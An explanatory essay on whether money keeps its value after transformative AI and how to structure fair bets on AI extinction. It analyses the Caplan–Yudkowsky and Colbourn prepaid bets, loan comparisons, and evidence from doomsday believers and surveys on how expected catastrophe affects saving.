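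People who want money for a cause may value each extra dollar as much as the last. If someone thinks helping two million people is twice as good as helping one million, their second million dollars is worth as much to them as their first, provided it helps as many people. But in a world of abundance it may help fewer, because poverty may have ended and other rich people may already be funding the same cause.

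Many people who say that money won't matter after AGI mean that saving now to spend then is a bad strategy, as one reader of L Rudolf L's essay explained, because the saver may be dead or dispossessed, or may gain little from being richer. L Rudolf L conceded that opening the essay by attacking the phrase was "probably a confusing and misleading move on my part". He was more concerned with how much power people would have once nobody needed their work.

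### Why money might matter as much, or more

L Rudolf L assumes that AI will do the vast majority of paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. He argues that money could then buy results more easily. At present, a rich person who wants a breakthrough has to find talented people, who are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often not very interested in money. With such AI, the buyer could instead copy an AI that does research as many times as they could pay for computers to run it. This would solve Kokotajlo's complaint that he was short of capable people rather than money, although the help might arrive only after his point of no return.

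Workers, meanwhile, would lose their main source of income and influence, because employers and governments have no reason to fear a strike by people whose work they don't need. L Rudolf L accepts that governments may pay everyone a basic income, but doubts that they will redistribute much wealth. He cites the history book *The Great Leveler* for the claim that all large reductions in inequality in the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

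One reader objected that even now, the company with the most capital does not reliably win. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money, data and computers than its rivals, yet it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good reason not to assume that wealth decides who wins. But Google was competing for scarce human researchers, so its difficulties are weak evidence about a world in which anyone with enough computers can copy the best researcher.

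In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They begin with Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. So as capital accumulated, each unit earned less, wages rose, and capital's share of national income in the developed world stayed between about 20% and 40%.

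Full automation would remove this limit. If 100 workers compete with 1,000 robots that do the same work equally well, each worker and each robot earns the same, so the robots' owners receive 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%, of the total income. With 100,000 robots, they receive 99.9%. Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share of income would approach 100%.

Trammell and Patel estimate the effect on inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general, with a coefficient well over 0.9. They suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone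 then faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

The kind of assets people own would matter, as well as the amount. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is unusually badly placed to gain from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it. They expect company shares to pay more, even if share prices fall, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. About a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

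These conclusions assume that people are no longer needed for any important kind of work. If AI left even a few such jobs to humans, Trammell and Patel accept that demand for labour could soar and its share of income might rise. The economist Brian Albrecht questions the forecast that labour's share will go to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026), he complains that it is easy to lose track of how much depends on each assumption, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly in *Dos Capital* that people who argue about AI in economic terms often leave their key assumptions unstated. For a bet, the most important assumptions are that people survive and that the law still protects their property.

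Even if labour's share did fall almost to zero, wages might not. If world income grew a thousandfold while labour's share dropped from 60% to 1%, total wages would still be about 17 times as high. A worker's pay falls if a machine can do her job for less than she now earns and no other job pays her as well. Whether she ends up poorer therefore depends on how cheap the machines are, and we can't infer it from their owners' share of income.

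### Land and other things that stay scarce

Some goods would remain scarce however productive AI became. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, and land in general might become much more valuable if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Energy and computing power would also have competing uses, and only one person can own the most admired house in town. Scarcity wouldn't necessarily keep k high, though, because it also means that a dollar buys less of the scarce good.

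If someone always spends half her money on housing and half on everything else, and a boom multiplies both her income and the price of housing by ten while other prices stay the same, she has the same housing as before and ten times as much of everything else. Under a simple form of logarithmic utility, an ordinary dollar is then worth a tenth as much to her as before, the same as if housing prices had not risen. The higher price means a dollar buys less housing, but it also leaves her with less housing than she would otherwise have, so extra housing is worth more to her, and the two effects cancel.

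The result changes if the parties adjust the stakes for inflation. A price index that gives the two kinds of spending equal weight rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A winner who was due $100 receives about $316, and k for an inflation-adjusted dollar is 0.32 rather than 0.1. Scarcity therefore makes a bet on a boom fairer to the person who predicted it, as long as the index includes the goods that have become more expensive, such as land.

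### An investor and a worker

Two people who live through the same transformation can have very different values of k. Suppose automation ends all wages and multiplies the income from shares by ten, an arbitrary figure. If a bettor spends all her income, and a fraction s of it came from shares before the transformation, her consumption is multiplied by 10s, so under logarithmic utility k is 1/(10s). The last column gives the break-even odds for someone who thinks the transformation has a 20% chance.

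| Share of income from investments beforehand | Consumption afterwards | k | Break-even implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times as high | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5 times as high | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| 10% | unchanged | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | half | 2 | 33.3% |
| 1% | a tenth | 10 | 71.4% |

The investor in the top row needs to win $4,000 for every $100 she stakes. The worker who got 5% of her income from shares loses her wages, so her consumption halves, and she needs to win only $200 for the same stake. Like the translator who bought insurance by betting, she should be glad to accept odds that look poor.

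The table is incomplete for most people, who have so little invested that government payments would matter more than their investments. Someone with no shares has a k of 2 if the government replaces half her old income, but a k of 0.1 if it pays her ten times her old income. Her k then depends more on politics than on technology. A bettor who expects governments to share the wealth should ask for much longer odds than one who expects them not to, even if both think the transformation equally likely.

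A bettor who doesn't know which future to expect should average the values of k rather than the levels of consumption. If she thinks she is equally likely to become ten times as rich or half as rich, her average consumption is 5.25 times its old level, and calculating k from that average would give 0.19. But k is 0.1 in the richer future and 2 in the poorer one, which average to 1.05, so the odds she needs are almost the same as if money kept its value. The poorer future has the larger effect on the average because she would need the winnings more in it.

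*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many people who expect transformative AI soon recommend saving nothing for retirement, while some recommend saving more than usual. Its author favours something in between.

The investor and the worker would not disagree about extinction, because k is then zero for both. A bettor who thinks that a transformation would be equally likely to kill her, make her ten times as rich or halve her consumption should set k to 0.7, the average of 0, 0.1 and 2. If she puts the chance of a transformation at 20%, she breaks even at an implied probability of about 15%. Even if she were certain to survive it, she would need to work out whether it would make her richer or poorer before deciding whether to ask for longer odds or accept shorter ones.

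## Does paying the pessimist first make the bet fair?

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction will be dead, so no odds can compensate them. In a *prepaid bet*, the optimist therefore pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world survives. In the earlier example, the pessimist put the chance of extinction at 60% and the optimist put it at 1%. Suppose the optimist pays $100 today, and the pessimist owes $200 on the deadline if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, the pessimist expects to gain $100 − 0.4 × $200 = $20, and the optimist expects to gain 0.99 × $200 − $100 = $98. They would expect the same gains from the simple $100 bet if money kept its value, so in theory prepayment removes the objection.

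### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

The best-known bet of this kind is between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Caplan announced in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. If prices rise by 3% a year until then, he will owe about $294. They agreed to choose another measure, or let a third party choose one, if the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable.

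Under these terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are "still running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore still owe Caplan money after an AI disaster that killed nearly everyone. Caplan also wins if somebody who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, although he probably could not collect. He does not win if somebody merely builds an AGI and releases it. Caplan wins if people still seem to be here and no AGI seems to have appeared, and Yudkowsky cannot argue that everyone is living in a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving them.

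An ordinary death does not cancel the debt, though it would in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir has to pay, provided the heir inherited more than $200.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat the bet as a forecast. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky decided to "exploit" this streak by offering him a bet he could win only if the world survived. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive in his announcement. In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He allowed that people might still draw conclusions from his terms, since survival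 until 2030 had seemed to him the most he could reasonably request, a gloomy remark that doesn't state a probability.

Another commenter there, entirelyuseless, described an older bet with Yudkowsky. The commenter had paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Unlike the 2017 bet, which Yudkowsky loses if dangerous AI is merely late, this one requires him to pay nothing until it arrives. Leaving interest aside, he can expect to gain from the older bet if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that such an AI will arrive without destroying the world.

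### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 he thought that AGI was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next ten years. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo, who had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause than preventing extinction, plans to give the money to an animal charity.

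Colbourn made a similar arrangement in March 2025 with bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) reports that bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. It is unclear whether he has paid the first instalment.

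His third bet is with Caplan, who announced in *Bet On It* on 21 April 2026 that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026). The other terms are the same as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan's two bets therefore have more than three years left.

The differences in wording would matter in a collapse. If AI killed 90% of people, Colbourn would owe bruce nothing, because fewer than a billion people would be left. He would still owe Caplan $500 at 2026 prices, which might be very hard to spare in a ruined world. A pessimist who fears collapse as well as extinction should prefer bruce's wording.

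### How sure the pessimist has to be

Money due in thirteen years is less of a burden than money due today, so the pessimist's calculation should include interest. Let A be the sum he receives now, B the sum he owes after T years at today's prices, and p his probability that extinction comes first. Let r be the yearly *real interest rate*, meaning the rate after inflation. A debt of B due in T years then costs him as much as B / (1 + r)^T today, but he pays it only if the world survives. If he spends A at once, he gains when:

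A > (1 − p) × B / (1 + r)^T

Rearranging this gives the belief he needs:

p > 1 − A(1 + r)^T / B

In Yudkowsky's case A / B is 1/2 and T is 13. At a real interest rate of 1%, (1 + r)^T is 1.138, so p must be above 1 − 0.569, or about 43%. A higher interest rate lowers the threshold because it makes a distant debt less of a burden.

The bet also implies an interest rate. If the world survives and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan's money will have doubled in thirteen years, a real return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Caplan's bet with Colbourn runs for 3.7 years from its announcement, which gives a return of about 21% a year.

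| Bet | Paid first | Owed if people survive | Implied real rate | Belief needed if r is 1% | Belief needed if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 43% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 | about 20% | 32% | 26% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 21% | 48% | 40% |

The row for bruce assumes that Colbourn gives the same probability of escaping both instalments. The last three rows also ignore that two of the payments went to a charity.

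Caplan called the bet with Colbourn a much better deal for himself than the one with Yudkowsky, because his money would double much sooner. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, since AI had advanced faster after 2017 than most people expected. At a real interest rate of 1%, the probability a pessimist must assign to extinction for the bet to be worth taking rises only from 43% in the Yudkowsky bet to 48% in the Colbourn bet, and fast progress could easily have raised a pessimist's estimate by that much. But at 5%, the required probability rises from 6% to 40%.

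Colbourn's forecast in 2024 was close to the threshold. According to Grilo, he thought extinction was about as likely as not by a date slightly after January 2028, so his gain of €10,000 and his roughly even chance of losing €20,000 almost cancelled out. Colbourn said he would have preferred a deadline five years away but accepted an earlier one to get the first such bet made.

### Is it only a loan?

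The economist Scott Sumner raised the most damaging objection in the comments on Caplan's 2017 post. "How is this different from any other loan?" he asked. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Extinction would cancel a bank debt just as it would cancel the pessimist's debt to the optimist, and neither contract needs a clause saying so.

Suppose a bank will lend Yudkowsky $100 for thirteen years at a real rate of 3%, with nothing to pay until the end. He would owe $147 at today's prices, compared with $200 under the bet. If the world ends he pays nothing either way, and if it survives the loan is $53 cheaper, so he should choose the loan whether he puts extinction at 1% or at 99%. If the bank charged 8%, he would owe it $272 and should choose the bet, regardless of p. An onlooker could therefore infer from his choice which rate is lower, but could not infer anything about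 p.

The blog post *doom loans* makes the same comparison for $100 now against $200 in ten years, which is a loan at 7.18% a year. Lenders already offer such loans, called balloon loans, in which the borrower repays everything at the end.

A pessimist with savings doesn't even need a bank loan. Someone with $10,000 in an account can spend an extra $100 on dinner tonight without Caplan's money. If the world ends, he will have had the same dinner and left some money unspent whether or not he took the bet. If it survives, he will be $100 poorer by the deadline if he paid for the dinner himself and $200 poorer if he took the bet, ignoring interest on his savings. The 43% threshold therefore applies only to a pessimist who would spend Caplan's money and has no cheaper source of it, such as savings or good credit.

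By the same reasoning, the optimist's beliefs about extinction don't matter if he would otherwise have saved the money. Extinction would have made Caplan's $100 in savings worthless too, so he only has to compare the returns if the world survives. At a real rate of 1%, his savings would grow to $114, while Yudkowsky will owe him $200. Even someone who was 90% sure of extinction but determined to save the $100 would do better to lend it to Yudkowsky. Only an optimist who would otherwise have spent the money needs to think extinction less than 43% likely. Caplan acknowledged that in his mind it was "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought such high rates very unlikely, though vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

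Sumner's objection is weaker for loans with monthly payments, because the borrower repays part of the debt before the world ends. If Colbourn borrowed $250 over 44 months at 12% a year, he would repay about $7 a month and $310 in all, compared with $500 for the bet, ignoring inflation. But if the world ended after 26 months, he would have repaid $183 on the loan, whereas with the bet he would have paid Caplan nothing. If he thought the world would either end in that month or survive past the deadline, he should prefer the bet if he put the chance of the end above about 51%. So choosing the bet over a loan of this kind is some evidence of pessimism.

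Colbourn said he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year when he made the bet with Grilo. A debt of €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028 at that rate, or €16,700 at 15%, whereas he will owe Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on the bet, called it a bad one for this reason and thought the relevant market was four-year personal loans. Colbourn replied that the rate on his crypto loans could rise and that he might lose the assets he had pledged. Those risks are real, but they would have to be large to make up for a difference of several thousand euros.

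Sumner granted that the bet might still be worth making as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record. But they could do that by publishing their predictions, and a published probability would be more informative than the terms of a loan.

### Will the pessimist repay?

An ordinary lender charges more to a borrower who might not pay. In a prepaid bet, this *credit risk* may grow the more sincerely the pessimist believes in the catastrophe, because he has less reason to save for the repayment. A commenter on Caplan's post made this point about Yudkowsky in 2017. Ted Sanders, another commenter, thought the main uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

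Grilo worked out how much of this risk he could accept. Global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028, so he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 he was due. From what he knew of Colbourn, he expected more than that. The same calculation gives a threshold of 60% for Caplan's bet with Colbourn but 94% for his bet with Yudkowsky, because money in shares would almost double over that bet's thirteen years. If Caplan would have bought shares with his $100, even a small chance that Yudkowsky forgets or refuses to pay makes the 2017 bet a poor investment.

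A commenter called Sasha doubted that a committed pessimist could promise repayment in good faith. Someone who expects extinction within four years has little reason to worry about his later reputation, and may think the money would do far more good spent on preventing extinction than repaid. Colbourn said he would reject this reasoning even if he thought the world was more than 90% doomed, because burning "the commons for short term gain" was the attitude that had created the danger. Grilo gave another reason for trusting him. Grilo expected the risk to look much the same in 2027, so Colbourn would not be much more desperate than he already was. If AI looks far more dangerous by then, this reason no longer holds, and Colbourn might want to keep the money for the same cause that led him to take the bet.

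The pessimist could pledge collateral so that the optimist doesn't have to trust him to repay, but this can defeat the purpose of paying him first. Suppose Colbourn had put €20,000 of his own money into escrow to guarantee the repayment. PauseAI would have received €10,000 from Grilo, but Colbourn could never have spent the €20,000, because it would go to Grilo if the world survived and be worthless if it did not. If Colbourn had given PauseAI €10,000 himself, the group would have received the same amount and he would still have had €10,000 to spend. A commenter on Grilo's post made this argument, which holds whatever probability Colbourn gives to extinction.

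The escrow could still leave Colbourn with more money than a simple donation would if he could invest the deposit. Suppose it grows by a factor of G before the deadline. If the world survives, he has €20,000 × G − €20,000 left with the bet and €10,000 × G with the donation, so the bet is better only if G is above 2. Colbourn expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double in the worlds where people survive. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who takes the bet for this reason is really betting on high returns to capital.

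A house makes better security than cash because the owner can live in it or rent it out until the debt is due. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and said that at worst he could sell a house he rented out. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract pledging the house would not be enforceable. A contract secured by cryptocurrency would need a very large deposit in case prices crashed. Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums at stake, but he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word.

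bruce tried to solve the legal problem by separating the two payments. The first was a donation, and Colbourn then promised a gift that depended on the human population. In common-law countries, a person can make a binding promise of a gift by signing a deed, even if he receives nothing in return. bruce published a template so that others could copy the arrangement, but warned that it did not guarantee that a court would enforce it.

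The parties could also determine the winner at the deadline and give the pessimist another year to pay. He could then spend everything before the deadline and earn the repayment once he knew he was going to live. This works well for a small bet, since someone who earns $50,000 a year could repay $500 with 1% of a year's income. A debt of $20,000 would take 40%, and the optimist would have to trust the pessimist not to change his mind about paying during the year.

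### How much the early money is worth

The 43% threshold assumes that the $100 does the pessimist as much good as $100 normally would. This is reasonable for a small sum, since a good dinner in 2017 is no less enjoyable if the world ends in 2029, but it may not be for a large one. Someone who receives $1 million one year before he expects to die will run out of things he wants to buy, and he cannot use it for the usual purposes of a large sum, such as providing for old age or for his children. Kokotajlo would have even less time to use the money, because he wanted it for work that had to be done before the point of no return.

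If the early payment is worth only half as much to the pessimist as an ordinary payment of that size, he should count A at half its value. That would raise the belief he needs in the 2017 bet from 43% to about 72%.

A donation can avoid this problem, since a charity may have urgent uses for sums that one person couldn't spend. Colbourn thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double the sum given in 2028. At that valuation, the threshold in his bet with Grilo falls below zero, and he gains even if he is certain that the world will survive until 2028. He valued early money so highly because he thought the danger was close, so the bet reflects his views, but nobody could work out his probability from its terms.

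It also made the bet easier for Grilo to accept. He was used to giving away several thousand euros a year, and he found it easier to justify the bet to his family as something like a donation. He thought Colbourn was more likely to repay because his motive was altruistic.

Colbourn's main reply to those who told him to borrow instead was that the bet was public. He wanted to back his view with money, and said that persuading even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did would be a win. The bet is also some evidence of sincerity, because its expected cost is lower for a sincere pessimist than for someone pretending to be one. Compared with a loan at 10%, it will cost him about €5,800 more, plus inflation, but only if people survive. Someone who thinks survival has a 50% chance expects to pay €2,900 of that, while someone who thinks it almost certain expects to pay nearly the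 full amount.

The bet is not strong evidence that Colbourn believes his estimate, because a campaigner with a much lower one might happily pay €5,800 for the attention. One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a test of beliefs while expecting to lose money and hoping to gain publicity for a cause. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, because he thought he had an even chance of never having to pay and hoped his investments would do well. He was less satisfied with his opponents, because he had wanted to bet against people who dismissed the danger, but most of the offers came from people who shared some of his concern.

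Small bets are an even weaker signal of sincerity. Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, mocked the idea that people could prove they were sincere about the most important issues of the day with a trivial fraction of their income over thirteen years.

### Should pessimists be borrowing heavily?

Sumner's objection can also count against the pessimist. If extinction cancels every debt, someone who expects it soon should want to borrow heavily. Caplan writes that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their last years, and that pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

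How much they should borrow depends on how likely they think extinction is before the debt falls due. Suppose someone earns the same real income every year, borrows a fraction b of it in each of the four years before a deadline, and repays over the following four years if the world survives. A real interest rate of about 5% means that each dollar borrowed costs $1.20 to repay. Under logarithmic utility, she should borrow until one more dollar of spending is worth no more to her than the repayment she expects to make:

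1 / (1 + b) = 1.2(1 − p) / (1 − 1.2b)

Solving for b gives:

b = [1 − 1.2(1 − p)] / [1.2(2 − p)]

| Chance of extinction before the deadline | Amount to borrow each year | Spending afterwards if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | 100% of income |
| 20% | 2% of income | 98% of income |
| 60% | 31% of income | 63% of income |
| 90% | 67% of income | 20% of income |

Caplan's argument is therefore strong against people who think extinction within a few years is very likely, and a longer repayment period would make it stronger. It has no force against someone who puts the chance at 10%, which is still alarmingly high. It also has little force against people who are sure that AI will eventually kill everyone but are unsure when. If they think there is only a 15% chance of extinction before the debt is due, they should not borrow on these terms.

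Even the most confident pessimists would struggle to borrow the amounts recommended in the table. The person who puts extinction at 90% would owe more than two and a half years' income by the deadline, before interest. Few banks would lend that much without security, and most would also want monthly payments from the start.

But pessimists can spend more by saving less instead of borrowing. They should normally do this first, because giving up 3% interest on savings is cheaper than paying 8% on a loan. Someone who stops paying into a pension because she expects AI to kill her is acting on her belief as Caplan recommends, but he would miss this if he asked only about her debts.

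Other pessimists want to spend their time and money on preventing the catastrophe, which may require them to stay solvent and trusted. If a campaigner borrowed heavily and went bankrupt after the date she had warned about, she would damage her cause. Colbourn, who thought he had about an even chance of surviving the next five years, planned to keep about half his money for the long term. Yet he also offered to take up to $250,000 in prepaid bets, which is more or less what Caplan says no pessimist does. Several people replied to Grilo's post that they would like to bet against Colbourn, one for a six-figure sum, but Colbourn found it hard to give them a reliable guarantee that he would repay.

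## How do people who expect the end of the world treat money?

Caplan doubts that AI pessimists mean what they say, because he has never met one who borrows as if the world were about to end. Economists had an unusual chance to test believers in May 2011, when followers of an American radio preacher expected the world to end within two weeks.

### $5 now or $500 after the Rapture

Harold Camping, president of the Christian network Family Radio, calculated from the Bible that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He predicted that God would take the saved to heaven that day, and that everyone else would suffer five months of chaos until God destroyed creation on 21 October. Camping's followers therefore expected to have no use for money after 21 May, whether they were saved or not.

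In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) based an experiment on this belief. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people $5 in cash to take part, plus a $3 donation to their organisation. They also recruited a comparison group from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also believe that Judgment Day is near, but hold that nobody can know the date. About half the people who read the consent form declined. Some others stayed away because the study looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers were probably under-represented.

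Each participant chose between a $5 cheque that day and a larger cheque payable in four weeks. On a page showing 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, participants circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed a coin to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag and paid the sum on it in four weeks if the participant had circled it, or $5 that day if not. The answers could not affect which ball was drawn, so nobody could gain by misstating a preference.

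A participant's *cutoff* is the smallest sum they circled. The 29 Adventists had a median cutoff of $7 and an average of about $20. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 refused every later sum, and the other wanted at least $200. The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study but excluded two who were only observers, as well as a mother and daughter because the mother had broken the rules by discussing the choice.

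If the world went on and the choice counted, a participant willing to wait for any sum above $5 could expect $79, so one who refused to wait gave up $74. The researchers also varied the chance that the choice would count. Some participants needed one coin to land heads, which made the expected cost of refusing about $37. Others needed four heads in a row, which made it less than $5. Cutoffs did not differ significantly between these conditions, but the sample was small and nearly every follower was at the top of the scale, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Ethics rules prevented much larger prizes, and nobody knows whether the followers would have turned down $5,000.

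### What a refusal reveals

Unlike the winnings from a simple bet on extinction, the later cheque in this experiment would be worth having if the prophecy failed, and only then. What mattered was therefore the follower's probability that the world would go on, and in that case money would keep its ordinary value. Let p be the probability of the Rapture, V the later sum, and d what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone sure of receiving it. A person who cares only about expected dollars is indifferent when:

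5 = d × (1 − p) × V

The median Adventist wanted $7, so d is 5/7. If V is $500, then 1 − p is 7/500, or 1.4%. Anyone who refuses $500 must therefore put the probability of the Rapture at 98.6% or higher. For the follower with the $200 cutoff, the probability is 96.5%.

These figures hold even if money keeps some value after the Rapture. If its relative value were k, 1 − p + pk would replace 1 − p in the formula. A refusal would then mean that 1 − p + pk was below 1.4%, so 1 − p, which is smaller, would be below 1.4% too.

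The calculation assumes that the followers were as patient as the Adventists and trusted the researchers as much, but moderate differences would hardly matter. If followers thought the later cheque had only a 50% chance of being good, the minimum belief would fall from 98.6% to 97.2%. Someone who refused purely out of impatience would have to value a dollar in four weeks at less than one cent today.

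A wish to look faithful is harder to rule out. Participants chose privately and anonymously, so they could not impress their friends. But the researchers checked the answer of anyone who circled nothing, and a follower might also want to be faithful in God's eyes. Augenblick and colleagues assume in their model that only complete belief earns salvation, and that people may choose to believe for that reason. A follower with private doubts might then have refused the $500 because accepting it felt like a lapse of faith. The experiment shows that followers would give up money in private for the prophecy, which a survey could not, but it cannot fully separate conviction from religious duty.

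The objection that a pessimist with savings doesn't need the optimist's money also applies here. A follower who expected to have $20 left in the bank on 21 May could have chosen the later cheque, spent $5 of her savings before that date, and been up to $495 better off if the world went on. Anyone with savings and the slightest doubt should have waited. Augenblick and colleagues prove a version of this in their appendix, where a person demands more than $5 only if they plan to keep less than $5 beyond the date.

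Some followers were emptying their bank accounts or winding down businesses. The Adventists had no such reason, but half of them still wanted at least $7 to wait a month, which is 40% interest. People seem to judge an offer like this without considering the rest of their money, and the experiment worked because both groups did so. An AI pessimist who compares every offer with a bank loan, as Kokotajlo did, might choose the later payment even if nearly certain of doom.

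The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact the followers again, so they studied 1,538 messages that members of an online forum posted in the month before and the month after 21 May. When the first deadline passed, the forum's moderator suggested that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. If a bet had relied on such believers to decide when the prophecy had failed, the winner might have waited a long time to be paid.

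### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Few people are as certain as Camping's followers, but many have thought a catastrophe quite likely. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, but by 1989 that share had fallen to 29%.

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war had lowered American saving, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to put off spending. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he tested this by adding a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the national saving rate after the Second World War. This kind of evidence only weakly supports a causal claim, because many other influences on saving changed over the same decades, and national totals cannot show whether the people who were afraid were the ones who saved less.

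*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings rather than adding to them. Greater fear also went with less favourable changes in saving and with lower planned saving relative to current saving. The relationship held when Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

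This is better evidence than the national figures, but it is still a correlation. Money troubles could make a person both gloomier about the world and less able to save, and controls may not capture all of these troubles. Fear of war also differs from fear of extinction, because survivors of a war might badly need their savings.

### Workers who worry about AI

People have a reason to save less if they expect AI to kill them, but more if they expect it to take their jobs. Research on ordinary workers is mostly about jobs, and its results conflict.

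In December 2024 and December 2025, the New York Fed asked a representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads about AI and saving. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* analyses the answers of those with jobs. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys. With other characteristics held constant, workers who feared losing their own job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than those who did not.

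The Boston Fed's economists had thought worried workers might save more, and they suggest that some were already short of money. Among all workers in 2025, 35% of those who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. When the economists accounted for this, the estimated effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less precise. The survey also asked about expectations rather than bank balances. The economists counted saving separately from investing, so a worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares might have said she would save less.

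Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found the opposite relationship in Luxembourg. In *Threats of AI?*, they report that workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans, especially if their jobs were less stable. They used *instrumental variables*, a method that relies on finding something that affects people's saving only by changing their worries. If that condition holds, their result is stronger evidence of causation than the American one, but the data alone cannot prove that it holds.

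Workers may also save more because they expect AI to make capital more important. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation transfers wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of those systems. Households that expect this have an incentive to save beforehand. The result is theoretical, but it means that saving more can also be a sensible response to short timelines.

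The best way to test whether expecting the end of the world changes how people treat money would be to give people different forecasts at random and then track what they do with their money. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did something like the first half of this in a survey. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they presented forecasts that put transformative AI as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The survey did not measure saving, but a forecast that barely changes how worried people are seems unlikely to change their pension contributions much.

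### Pessimists without a date

AI pessimists face the same suspicion as Camping's followers. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who asked an AI pessimist whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education. The man avoided the question, and Bloom guessed that the man's views had no effect on how he lived.

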